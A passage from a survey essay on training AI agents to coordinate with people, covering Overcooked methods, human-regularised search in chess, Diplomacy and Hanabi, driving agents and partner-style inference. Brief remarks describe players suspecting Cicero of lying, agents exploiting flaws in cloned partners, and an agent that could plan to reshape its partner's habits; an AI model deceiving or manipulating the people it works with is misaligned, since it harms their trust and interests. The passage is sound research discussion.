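| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| FCP | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| MEP | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| CEC | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
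| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

CEC did far worse than FCP in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, and its average over these four kitchens was lower (132 against 160). Jha and colleagues had found that CEC did better than FCP across all five. MEP's entropy bonus didn't help here either, since plain FCP beat MEP in every kitchen.

I would be cautious about any ranking based on these numbers.

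In Forced Coordination, self-play agents paired with agents from separate runs scored 10 here but 138 in the experiment by Gessler and colleagues, although they scored about 200 with their own copies in both. Training details can evidently matter more than the choice of method. Kang and colleagues also tuned their own method for each environment and gave FCP 30 million training steps, while Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion.

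### Varying the kitchens and the partners

Jha and colleagues tried varying the partners as well as the kitchens, which might remove conventions that varied kitchens alone leave in place. When they combined CEC with the partly random partners of E3T, the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspect that the combination made training too noisy and would need larger networks and more time.

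Zhang and colleagues got it to work with Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They train several self-play agents across generated kitchens, save early, middle and late versions of each, and freeze them. A new agent then practises with this pool across generated kitchens, maximising

E_{m, partner} [ J_m(agent, partner) ]

The agent also has to predict the next state of the kitchen from its memory of the game and its own action. It can't do this well without anticipating what its partner will do, so the task pushes the network to keep track of the partner. Removing this task clearly lowered scores with new partners.

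In the foraging task, when both the partner and the locations were unfamiliar, CEC scored about half as much as CECP. The researchers then had 73 people play Overcooked with the agents. Each person played one 200-step game with each agent in one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. CECP scored significantly higher than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC and one other method, and people rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating. The comparison did not include E3T, which had scored higher than CEC when playing with people in the same two kitchens.

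The gain probably didn't come from an unusually varied pool. By the Jensen–Shannon measure, CECP's partners differed from one another about as much as FCP's did (0.30 against 0.31) and much less than CoMeDi's.

### Heads or tails

In the comments under his post *Human-AI Collaboration*, Rohin Shah, who worked on the 2019 Overcooked study, raised a more basic objection to training for every kind of partner. He argued that the more kinds of agent you must be ready for, the less well you can coordinate with them. Suppose you and a partner must say the same word, either "heads" or "tails", without consulting. You can probably manage this with a human, but you have no hope with an arbitrary agent.

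If a fraction p of partners say "heads", the best an agent can do in a single round is succeed with probability max(p, 1 − p). If nine people in ten say "heads", an agent that knows this succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that trained with a balanced pool succeeds half the time if it picks a word at random, and more training with the same pool won't help, because the pool contains no evidence that people lean towards one answer.

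Shah was replying to a commenter who had suggested that an agent might do best to learn nothing about people beforehand and adapt to whoever is there. The commenter argued that a powerful enough learner, starting with a preference for simple explanations, would make only a small number of mistakes. In a simple version of this argument, the partner is one of 96 known players who never act at random. The agent predicts each move by a majority vote among the players that still fit what it has seen. Every wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining players, so the agent can make at most six mistakes.

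Shah doubted that the number would be small in practice, or that real systems would be powerful enough to learn this way. (A real person also won't be on the list of 96.) He added that an agent which updates on what its partner does *is* learning about people. The commenter accepted that it might be, but argued that designers can find and use a model trained on human behaviour in many contexts, whereas a purely adaptive agent has no need to tell a person apart from the person's phone or car. Shah mostly agreed that AI systems will eventually just work well with whatever is around them, though he expected them to have a good concept of "human" by then.

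Learning during play can help more in some games than in others. A single round of heads or tails gives an agent nothing to learn from. A one-minute game of Overcooked has hundreds of steps, and most mistakes waste a few seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could be used to predict from a CECP agent's internal state whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and that the predictions became more accurate as the game went on. They didn't find this when they ran the same test on a CEC agent.

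The agent also acted differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation, a nearby pot held one onion and a pot further away held two. With a skilled partner, the agent put its onion in the nearby pot, apparently expecting the partner to add the next one. With a weak partner, it tended to head for the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. Its estimates of skill also loosely matched how much Overcooked experience people reported. But skill is fairly coarse information about a partner, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's internal state doesn't capture a partner's specific intentions.

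Shah returned to the question in issue 169 of the Alignment Newsletter, where he discussed FCP as an example of a wider choice in AI design. Developers can train a system on the task they care about, which here means playing with people or human models. Or they can train it on a broader task that they hope includes the real one, as when they train a language model on internet text and then prompt it to do something specific. He thought the broader approach had proved powerful in recent years, but that it is often hard to get such a system to do exactly what developers want. For example, an FCP agent won't learn quirks of human play that it could use to be more efficient, while an agent trained with a human model could, at least in theory. He also suggested a hybrid, in which developers train broadly and then fine-tune on the task of interest.

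The later studies don't measure how much those quirks matter, because Jha and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues all left behaviour-cloning play agents out of their tests with people. The direct comparison therefore still depends largely on the 2021 study and its few recorded games. Liang and colleagues' 2024 tests of their GAMMA method provide some evidence that human data helps, since using it gave better results on a harder layout.

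## How can an agent play well and still play as people expect?

Behaviour-cloning play uses human data only to model the partner, and doesn't keep the agent's own moves close to what people do. The agent may therefore learn odd moves that get a good reply from the cloned partner but would confuse a person. A developer could use the cloned model itself as the agent, but that model would copy people's mistakes and make errors in situations the recordings don't cover.

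Chess gives a sense of how much strength an agent can lose by imitating people. Maia, a chess engine by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, is a set of neural networks that predict which move a person of a given skill will play. Each network learned from roughly ten million online games between players in one narrow band of ratings. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested three of the networks, which predicted the exact move 51% to 53% of the time.

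If the weakest network always plays its most probable move, it seems to play better than the people it copies, because their individual mistakes average out. The strongest network, which learned from players rated 1900 to 1999, plays hundreds of rating points below them except in very fast games. Strong players probably plan further ahead, while the network picks a move directly from the current position.

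An agent trained for reward may play well but not as people expect. When Bakhtin and colleagues took Diplomacy networks that imitated people and trained them further in self-play, the agent's moves became less and less like human moves. Starting from human play evidently isn't enough, so researchers add a penalty throughout training for departing from it.

### The penalty and what it does

Let τ be the behaviour-cloned policy and π the agent's policy. In each state, the agent maximises

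Σ_a π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where Q(a) is the return it can expect after action a, and

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(a) · log( π(a) / τ(a) )

is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the agent puts more weight on actions that people rarely take. The parameter λ sets the price of departing from human play. An agent that optimises this kind of objective is human-regularised.

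The probabilities must add up to one, so at the best policy the derivative with respect to each π(a) equals the same constant c:

Q(a) − λ · log( π(a) / τ(a) ) − λ = c

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

Suppose people choose action A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, but B is better, with Q(A) = 1 and Q(B) = 2. The agent's odds of choosing A over B are then 4 · exp(−1/λ). It picks A about 60% of the time at λ = 1 and about 7% of the time at λ = 0.25. When λ is very large, it picks A about 80% of the time, as people do.

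The agent also departs from human habits more often when the gain from doing so is larger. If B were better by only 0.01, the agent with λ = 0.25 would still pick A about 79% of the time.

If τ gives every action the same probability, the formula becomes the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1/λ. The human-regularised version also accounts for what people tend to do in each situation. But if τ gives an action zero probability, the formula does too, however good the action is.

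### Looking ahead without leaving human play

An agent needs values for Q to use the formula, and in a game these depend on what the other players do next. Jacob and colleagues estimate them by search, which means simulating possible continuations before each move. Their method for games with simultaneous moves is called piKL.

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues could use Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method in game programs such as AlphaZero. Guiding this search with a cloned policy approximates the same compromise between reward and human play. The penalty in this approximation uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, but they found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little.

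Adding a short search to the strongest Maia network raised its accuracy in predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. The weakest network improved only from 51.1% to 51.3%, which fits the idea that stronger players plan more. With some search settings, the network also won more than 90% of games against the original while predicting people better, so a developer doesn't always have to choose between strength and human-like play. When the search gave too little weight to the cloned policy, accuracy fell below that of the network alone. This may be why Maia's developers found that search made predictions much worse when they tried it with a standard engine's settings.

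Diplomacy needs a different procedure because all seven players move at once. Jacob and colleagues studied the "no-press" version, in which players can communicate only through their moves. On each turn, a cloned policy proposes up to 30 likely actions for every player, and a second network estimates how good the resulting positions would be. piKL then runs many rounds in which every player chooses by the formula above, where Q(a) is the average value of action a against the other players' choices so far. The average policy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium in which no player can increase its expected value, minus the penalty, by changing only its own policy.

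With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as well as the cloned policy did and scored 1.4 times as much against six clones. With λ = 0.001, it predicted people's orders better than search with no penalty did and scored about 5% more. Playing somewhat like a person evidently helped the agent against human-like players.

### Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues extended piKL and used it to train Diplodocus, an agent for no-press Diplomacy. With a single value of λ, piKL models all players as equally attached to human habits, so they replaced it with a range. During a game, Diplodocus predicts the players' actions by drawing λ at random from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. It chooses its own action with the lowest of these, so it plays mostly for reward, except on the first turn, when it stays closer to human openings.

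The same calculation runs during self-play training, so the value network learns what positions are worth if all players continue in a fairly human way but blunder less often than the cloned policy.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents, BRBot and DORA, in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was an AI but not which one. BRBot is an approximate best response to the cloned policy, so it is the Diplomacy counterpart of behaviour-cloning play. DORA learned by self-play without human data. The table gives the agents' scores with people and in a pool of other AI agents, with standard errors. An equal share would be 14.3%.

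| Agent | Score with people | Score in the AI pool |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 13% ± 1 |

Both versions of Diplodocus had higher averages than everyone who played more than two games. But as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over BRBot is much clearer in the AI pool, but five of the eight agents there used versions of piKL, and Diplodocus, unlike BRBot, had trained with players of that kind.

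Three expert players also reviewed games from each agent without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak. They complained that BRBot gave nonsensical support orders and signalled friendship to everyone at once, which made its signals uninformative. One would expect this behaviour from an agent that had learned what works on a cloned partner.

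### Cicero

Most Diplomacy players also negotiate in private between moves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which combines piKL with a language model that reads and writes messages. In Cicero, the cloned policy τ depends on the conversation as well as the board, so a message can change what Cicero predicts.

In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England's fleet will withdraw, and it withdraws its own. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and stays to defend. If England asks it to abandon two territories as part of the deal, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because giving up the territories would leave it too exposed. Cicero predicts a player's move from what people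 usually do after such a conversation and from what would benefit that player, without labeling messages as honest or dishonest.

For its own move, Cicero picks the action with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · log τ(a)

where u(a) is the action's expected value against the predicted moves of the others. This is the action that gets the most weight in the earlier formula. Here λ is 0.003, lower than the values Cicero uses to predict other players, so it can depart from the usual human move when that move is poor. The planned moves then guide the language model, and a set of filters removes messages that are nonsensical or don't match the plan.

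Cicero played 40 games in an online league, and the other players did not know it was an AI agent. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked at how much of this success came from communication. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, they let three of the seven copies send messages. A copy gained only 0.2 more territories by sending messages about moves than by sending random messages from old games (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, it gained 2.8 more territories by playing as France instead of Russia.

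In 24 later games, two to four people played and copies of Cicero took the other places. A copy won 20 of these games. If all players had been equally good, copies would have won about 14, because they held 99 of the 168 places.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also asked people to enter their planned moves before each negotiation, to see when a message changed someone's mind. People followed 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions that differed from their plans and 21.1% of other people's. Players suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people. Cicero seems to have broken fewer promises than people did, but the software that detected broken promises was right only about half the time. These players knew that bots were in the game and had become fairly good at spotting them by the end, which may have made them more suspicious than the league players.

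### Diplomacy is not a common-payoff game

Players' scores in Diplomacy always add up to 100%, so any gain for the agent is a loss for someone else. An agent can do well by exploiting people's mistakes, so a high score doesn't show that its allies were better off. One of the experts thought Diplodocus-High put little effort into cooperation, yet it had the highest average score of the four agents.

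The results on prediction should carry over to shared tasks. Search with a penalty for departing from human play predicted people at least as well as imitation did and played much more strongly, while self-play without a penalty drifted away from human play. The scores don't carry over, so we need a game in which both players get the same reward to show that a human-regularised agent is a good teammate.

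### Three steps in Hanabi

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, ran such a test in two-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25. They cloned a policy from about 240,000 games on an online platform, and it scored 19.7 when paired with itself. As a baseline, they trained an ordinary best response to this clone. It scored 23.2 with the clone, but they suspected it had learned to exploit the clone's imperfections. They built their own agent, piKL3, in three steps intended to prevent this.

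The first step builds a better human model. Two players start from the clone and search before each move, with a penalty for departing from the clone's play. The weight of this penalty, λ, varies from about 1 to 10, so some players are stronger and others stay closer to human play. The researchers generated 250,000 games this way, which took 500 graphics processors 42 hours, and trained a new model to imitate them. This model takes the typical value of λ as an input, so it can imitate different skill levels. Paired with itself, it scored between 21.8 and 22.7.

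Next, the researchers train a best response to the new model, again with a penalty for departing from the original clone. The agent picks the action with the highest Q(a) + λ · log τ(a), with λ = 0.1. An action that people choose a tenth as often as another must therefore have an expected score at least 0.23 points higher for the agent to prefer it. When two actions are about equally good, the agent picks the one people would expect.

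The last step protects the agent in unfamiliar situations, where a neural network's choice can be arbitrarily bad. Before each move in a real game, the agent guesses which cards it might hold and simulates how each legal move would turn out. A few simulated turns are often enough to reveal a disastrous mistake. A strong penalty keeps the agent close to the policy from the second step unless the simulations show that another move is much better.

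### Two experiments with Hanabi players

In the first experiment, 56 volunteers with different amounts of experience each played one game with a human expert, one with the baseline agent and one with piKL3. They played the games in random order and didn't know who their partner was. Each expert had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The table gives the average scores. Two complete newcomers are included only in the first row.

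| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents were better partners for strangers than the human experts were, but the evidence is fairly weak. A team that loses all three lives scores zero, so scores vary a lot, and the 2.6-point gap between piKL3 and the experts is only about 1.4 standard errors if the games are independent. The difference between the two agents is well within the margin of error.

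Experts did very well with other experts, probably because they knew the same conventions, but they did badly with beginners. The agents, which had learned from a broad mix of players, did more evenly across partners of different skill levels. An agent that plays as people expect therefore has to fit the particular people it meets, because expert conventions are of little use with someone who has never learned them.

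In the second experiment, expert players alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 22.2 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.2 over 111 games with the baseline. They got a perfect score in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the baseline.

Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the average score and 0.058 for perfect games, and call the results "strongly suggestive". But those values match one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. Games by the same expert are also unlikely to be independent. The advantage of piKL3 over plain behaviour-cloning play is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it. They also can't show which of the three steps helped, because the researchers lacked the resources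 to test them separately.

The main practical obstacle is getting enough data. The clone learned from about 240,000 games, whereas the Overcooked studies had at most 17 games per kitchen. With so little data, τ would predict human play poorly, and the penalty would pull the agent toward the clone's errors as strongly as toward real human habits.

### When the strongest engine is not the best teammate

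The right move can also depend on what a partner is able to do next. A chess sacrifice may win only if every later move is exact, so a simpler plan is better if a weaker player has to make some of those moves.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tests this in versions of chess where a strong engine and a less skilled partner play on the same side. Engines that aim for the objectively best move were inadequate partners for weaker engines because they aren't designed to take the partner into account. The researchers developed three ways to train agents for such partners, and the resulting agents outperformed a top engine based on AlphaZero in the shared games, although they were weaker than it in ordinary chess.

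The partners here were weaker engines, so the result concerns differences in skill more than human habits. It still shows that a penalty for unusual moves isn't always enough, because a move can be normal for a strong player but lead to a position the partner can't handle. To avoid such moves, the agent needs Q values computed for the partner's actual level of play. piKL3 does something similar by training with human models of different strengths.

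### Driving with a pinch of human data

Drivers also rely on conventions, such as who goes first at a four-way stop. Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied human-regularised self-play to driving in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024). Human driving data keeps the agents from developing their own driving style.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) examines how much human data an agent needs to play well and still play as people expect. The researchers combined about 60 years of simulated self-play driving with 30 minutes of recorded human driving, which is 0.04% of a large public dataset. Agents trained without the human data sometimes drove aggressively and squeezed through narrow gaps, while those trained with it waited for others to pass and coordinated markedly better with human proxies.

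Half an hour of recordings is far less data than the 240,000 games used for piKL3. One possible reason so little was enough is that an agent already learns to steer, avoid collisions and reach its destination through self-play, so the recordings only have to shift it towards one style of driving. Hanabi conventions are more intricate, and an agent can't learn them from a few examples. But the driving result comes from tests with human proxies, and real drivers may react to the agents differently.

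## How does an agent adapt to one particular person?

Suppose half the people who use a ring-shaped kitchen always walk clockwise and the other half anticlockwise. An agent that picks a direction earns 10 points with people who share it and nothing with the rest, while an agent that stands aside earns 6 with anybody. Picking a direction earns 5 on average, so the best response to the whole group is to stand aside, even though each person would do better with an agent that went their way.

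The agent can avoid this compromise if it works out early what kind of person it is playing with. Training with varied partners can teach it to do this if its network has memory, but it may instead learn the safe policy because that is easier. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a small signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob gains a point for guessing the number correctly, loses one for a wrong guess, and scores zero if he declines to guess. He then learns the true number.

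Every Alice has her own code. If Bob faces a large, even mix of codes and doesn't learn, his best strategy is to bail out every time, which scores nothing. If each letter always stands for a different number, a Bob who bails out only on letters he can't yet decode misses at most three rounds and scores at least 13. When Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with more and more Alices, he struggled to adapt and drifted towards using the same fixed policy with every Alice.

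### People as hidden types

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, assume that each person acts from a policy μ(b | s, z). Here b is the person's action, s is the state, and z is a hidden style, which might reflect skill, reaction speed or a preferred route. If D is the distribution of styles among people, the agent should maximise

E_{z∼D} [ J(agent, μ_z) ]

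A person keeps the same z for the whole game, so early moves carry information about later ones. Bayes' rule shows how much:

P(z | moves so far) ∝ P(z) · Π_i μ(b_i | s_i, z)

Suppose one type of person circles the kitchen clockwise 90% of the time and another type does so 20% of the time, and both are equally common. After one clockwise move, the probability that the person is the first type is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. After two, it is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.04), or about 95%. The agent should then expect a third clockwise move with 87% probability. If the person moves anticlockwise next, the probability of the first type drops to 72%.

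A model of the average person gives each move a 55% chance of being clockwise, regardless of how the person has moved so far. This is right for single moves, but it implies that ten clockwise moves in a row happen in only about 0.25% of games. They actually happen in about 17%, because half the people are of the first type, and those people make ten in a row about 35% of the time.

The update can also make an agent confident in a type that fits poorly. Someone who goes clockwise 70% of the time matches neither type, but after 14 clockwise moves out of 20, Bayes' rule favours the 90% type by more than 5,000 to 1. The rule compares only the types on the list, so the list has to cover the people the agent will meet.

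### GAMMA: drawing partners from a space of styles

Liang and colleagues learn the styles from recorded games instead of listing them by hand, and use them to create training partners. Their method, GAMMA, relies on a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress data into a short code and reconstruct it. The encoder reads part of a game and gives a probability distribution over z, which here is a list of 16 numbers. The decoder takes a z drawn from that distribution, together with the player's game so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

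E[ Σ_t log p(a_t | z, game so far) ] − β · KL( q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I) )

where q is the encoder's distribution, N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution and β is a weight. The first term rewards accurate predictions, which gives the encoder a reason to put useful information about the player into z. The second term keeps the codes close to the standard normal distribution, so a random draw from it should decode into a plausible player.

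GAMMA trains the agent by reinforcement learning, as in fictitious co-play. At the start of each game, it draws a new code z, which the decoder uses to choose the partner's actions but the agent isn't given. A code between those of two recorded players can produce a partner that mixes their styles, so the agent isn't limited to training with a fixed pool of partners.

The recordings can come from artificial partners or people. Developers can generate as many games as they want with artificial partners, and Liang and colleagues generated 100,000 per dataset. They had only 15 human games for Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones for a new kitchen. They trained the autoencoder on the artificial games and fine-tuned it on the human ones. They then encoded the human games, averaged the codes to get z̄, and drew training partners from N(z̄, I) instead of N(0, I). This centres the partners on human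 play but keeps the same spread, so the agent still trains with a wide range of styles.

### Human data against artificial partners

Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people recruited through Prolific. Each person played one-minute games with the agents in random order. The new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, adds tomatoes to Counter Circuit, so players can make two kinds of soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table gives average scores for agents trained directly with the original partners and for agents trained with partners GAMMA generated from the same source. For human recordings, "direct" means behaviour-cloning play.

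| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP and human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

GAMMA helped with every artificial source, though the gain for MEP in Counter Circuit was not significant (p = .64). With MEP, its clearest success was in the harder kitchen, where the score rose from 64 to 88. But GAMMA could not make up for a poor source. The CoMeDi partners never used tomatoes, so the partners GAMMA generated from them didn't either, and both agents did badly in the harder kitchen.

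Behaviour-cloning play was the best of the older methods in that kitchen, scoring 85. It also beat fictitious co-play in both kitchens, although Strouse and colleagues found the opposite in 2021. The methods had different resources in the two studies. Liang and colleagues built fictitious co-play from 8 self-play runs instead of 32, and they had more human data for Counter Circuit than Strouse and colleagues did. Liang and colleagues also trained agents for 150 million steps if they used human data and 100 million if they didn't.

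Even so, the result suggests that human data matters more when a game allows more strategies. An agent trained with artificial partners may not encounter the strategies people use, or may spend much of its training on ones they never use. A few dozen human games at least show which strategies are common.

The combined version of GAMMA had the highest average score in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues say it beat the strongest earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but the scores in their table give gains of about 20% and 9%. In the harder kitchen, its lead over behaviour-cloning play was not significant (p = .43), and generating partners from human recordings alone scored lower than behaviour-cloning play. Most of the evidence that GAMMA improves on a simple human model therefore comes from the other kitchen, Counter Circuit.

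### Inferring habits during play

An agent trained with GAMMA has to recognise a person's style through its general memory of the game. Liang and colleagues tried giving it an estimate of z directly. The agent learned faster at first, but its score later fell, apparently because it relied too heavily on the encoder.

The Boltzmann policy distribution, which Laidlaw and Dragan proposed in 2022, does infer habits explicitly during play. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann model's exponential rule to whole policies instead of single actions. Before the agent has seen any actions, a policy π has probability

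p(π) ∝ exp( β · J(π) )

where J(π) is its expected return. Good policies start out more likely, but the person is assumed to follow one policy throughout, so a repeated mistake becomes evidence of a habit.

In the earlier example of the walk to work, B is the shortest of three routes. Suppose the starting probabilities are 80% for a habit of taking B and 10% for each of the others, and that people follow their habit on 90% of days and take each of the other two routes on 5%. The probability that a person has a habit of taking A rises to 67% after one walk along A and 97% after two.

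A game like Overcooked has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan use a generative network to represent the distribution over policies and a sequence model to update predictions from the person's actions so far. They report that this method predicted people's actions and supported collaboration about as well as models based on imitation, with far less human data. The method requires a known reward, and it needs more evidence to recognise a habit that greatly reduces reward, because it gives such habits a low starting probability.

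This model is structured because it explains a person's actions by their goals, an approach researchers often call "theory of mind". In the 2019 driving experiments described earlier, Choudhury and colleagues found that structured models needed much less data than black-box ones, though the black-box models did better when they had enough data from actual interaction.

An agent with a new partner may have seen only a few seconds of their play, which puts it at the low-data end of that comparison. To learn quickly, it needs some structure, which can come from an assumption about goals, as in the Boltzmann policy distribution, or from styles learned in advance from many other players. Most recent work takes the second approach.

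### Choosing a strategy as the game goes on

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) starts with the same kind of autoencoder as GAMMA, but divides the autoencoder's codes into clusters and treats each cluster as a strategy. Its agent, TALENTS, trains with generated partners and is given each partner's cluster, so it can learn a different response to each strategy.

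With a new partner, TALENTS has to infer the cluster. It starts with equal weights w_c. At every step, the decoder predicts what a partner from each cluster would do, and once the partner has acted, the agent updates the weights in two stages:

w_c ← w_c · p_c(actual action)^η, rescaled to add up to 1

w_c ← (1 − α) · w_c + α / K

Here p_c is the probability that cluster c assigned to the partner's action, η is the learning rate, K is the number of clusters and α is a small constant. With η = 1, the first stage is Bayes' rule. The second stage gives every cluster a minimum weight, so the agent can quickly shift weight to a different cluster.

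In the ring kitchen, an agent using plain Bayesian updating is so sure of the first type after 20 clockwise moves that it would need to see 15 anticlockwise moves to reverse its judgement. With α = 0.05, it would need to see only two.

Li and colleagues confirmed the benefit by replacing an artificial partner with a different one halfway through a game. A version of the agent without the second stage did not detect the change and earned less in the second half.

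They also recruited 119 people for a cooking game with two recipes and timed orders. Each person played a four-minute round with TALENTS, one with a GAMMA agent and one with an agent trained as a single best response to a population of partners. Team scores were significantly higher with TALENTS than with either other agent (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003). The degrees of freedom suggest that about 86 people remained in this analysis after the researchers removed inactive players. TALENTS had learned only from artificial partners, and Li and colleagues warn that it can adapt only to people whose behaviour resembles its training data.

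Ni and colleagues put two partners in the same cluster if the two score nearly as much with each other as with their own teammates. They train a specialist for each cluster and let the agent switch between specialists at every step.

To choose a specialist, the agent predicts what the partner will do next with the "interact" button, such as taking an onion from a pile. One network predicts this for partners in general, and others predict it for each cluster. The agent picks the specialist for the cluster whose predictions have been closest to the general ones over the game so far. It starts with a random specialist because it has no earlier predictions to compare.

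This method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when each player could see only part of the kitchen. Its choices generally improved with more observation. But Ni and colleagues tested it only with artificial partners, whose strategies stayed fixed, so the experiments don't show how well it would cope with a person who changed strategy halfway through.

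### When the partner is out of sight

An agent can't update on its partner's actions if it doesn't see them. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies a cooking game in which each player sees only the nearby squares. The agent, PIP, keeps a separate memory about the partner and updates it at every step from its own view. From this memory, it predicts where the partner is now and where they will be up to 20 steps later. It also predicts the partner's actions over the next nine steps and their general tendencies after that.

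In the most open kitchen, PIP scored 249 with unfamiliar artificial partners, compared with 163 for a GAMMA agent. Blocking information from the separate memory lowered PIP's scores, and the drop was largest with the partners it saw least.

The separate memory seems important. When Yang and colleagues added similar prediction tasks directly to the GAMMA agent's main network, its score fell to 89. But Zhang and colleagues had found that a prediction task helped their agent, so the benefit evidently depends on what the agent predicts and how the task fits into its network.

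Sixty-six people then played with PIP, a GAMMA agent and an agent that had trained with especially difficult generated partners. They earned the most reward with PIP and ranked it first most often. Training PIP requires the partner's true positions and actions, including those the agent can't see. A simulator records these automatically, but they would be hard to collect in a real workplace.

### People who learn

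All these methods treat a person's style as something to discover, but people also change as they play. In the study by Liang and colleagues, where about half the participants had described themselves as new to Overcooked, people scored more as they played more games. People also learn how a particular agent behaves, so their style depends partly on what the agent has done.

Suppose two cooks meet head-on in a ring-shaped kitchen. One of them has to turn back, because if neither does they are stuck, and if both do they meet again on the other side. If the person turns back with probability q and the agent with probability r, the meeting ends well with probability

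q · (1 − r) + r · (1 − q)

The agent should always turn back if q, the probability that the person gives way, is below one half, and always keep going if q is above it. Suppose the agent trained with people who rarely gave way, so it always turns back. A person who has learned to give way 80% of the time will need five meetings on average to get past this agent, compared with 1.25 if it always kept going.

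Updating q during play would fix this, but only up to a point. If both cooks keep switching to suit the other's last move, they may go on blocking each other. The agent would do better with a model of how the person learns, which predicts how q will change in response to its own behaviour. In terms of hidden styles, the model needs a rule such as

P(z_{t+1} | z_t, s_t, a_t, b_t)

in which the next style depends on the current one and on what both players just did. An agent with such a model could also plan to change its partner's habits, which raises safety questions of its own.

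Li and colleagues' mathematics allows a partner's style to change, but each partner they generate keeps one strategy for a whole game. TALENTS can therefore adapt to a change after it happens, but its training doesn't include partners who are learning from it.

GAMMA comes slightly closer to modeling how a person adapts to the agent, because its decoder takes the game so far as input and can reproduce reactions that appear in the recordings. But the recordings come from games between people, so they don't show how someone learns to work with this agent. Carroll and colleagues suggested retraining the human model on games with the current agent. This would capture some of that learning, but the developer would have to collect new data whenever the agent changed substantially.

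Another option is to make the agent easier for the person to learn. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a separate model to predict an agent's next three actions from the last ten steps, and displayed the predictions as arrows and icons on the screen. They did not change the agent. They divided 87 people into groups that saw these predictions, random predictions or none.

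The real predictions raised scores in four of five kitchens, with both self-play and fictitious co-play agents, and people felt they could better tell what their partner would do. Random predictions didn't help. In the fifth kitchen, the division of work was obvious and the cooks' routes hardly crossed, so people had little need to know where the agent was going.

The predictor was trained on games between AI agents, and it was usually less accurate when a person was playing. In one kitchen, its accuracy in predicting the self-play agent fell from 76% to 60%. The agent's next move depends partly on what its partner does, so even a model of the agent can lose accuracy from distribution shift when the partner is human.

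## Can language models stand in for people in training and testing?

Most of the human models described so far need recordings of people doing the task, which don't exist for most tasks. Language models may offer a way around this. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, mostly by people, so a language model is a kind of behaviour-cloned model whose recorded actions are words. If developers can describe a task in words, they can use the model to guess what a person would do, without recordings of anyone doing it. The model may also have learned facts about people that practice in a game can't supply, such as whether most of them say "heads" or "tails".

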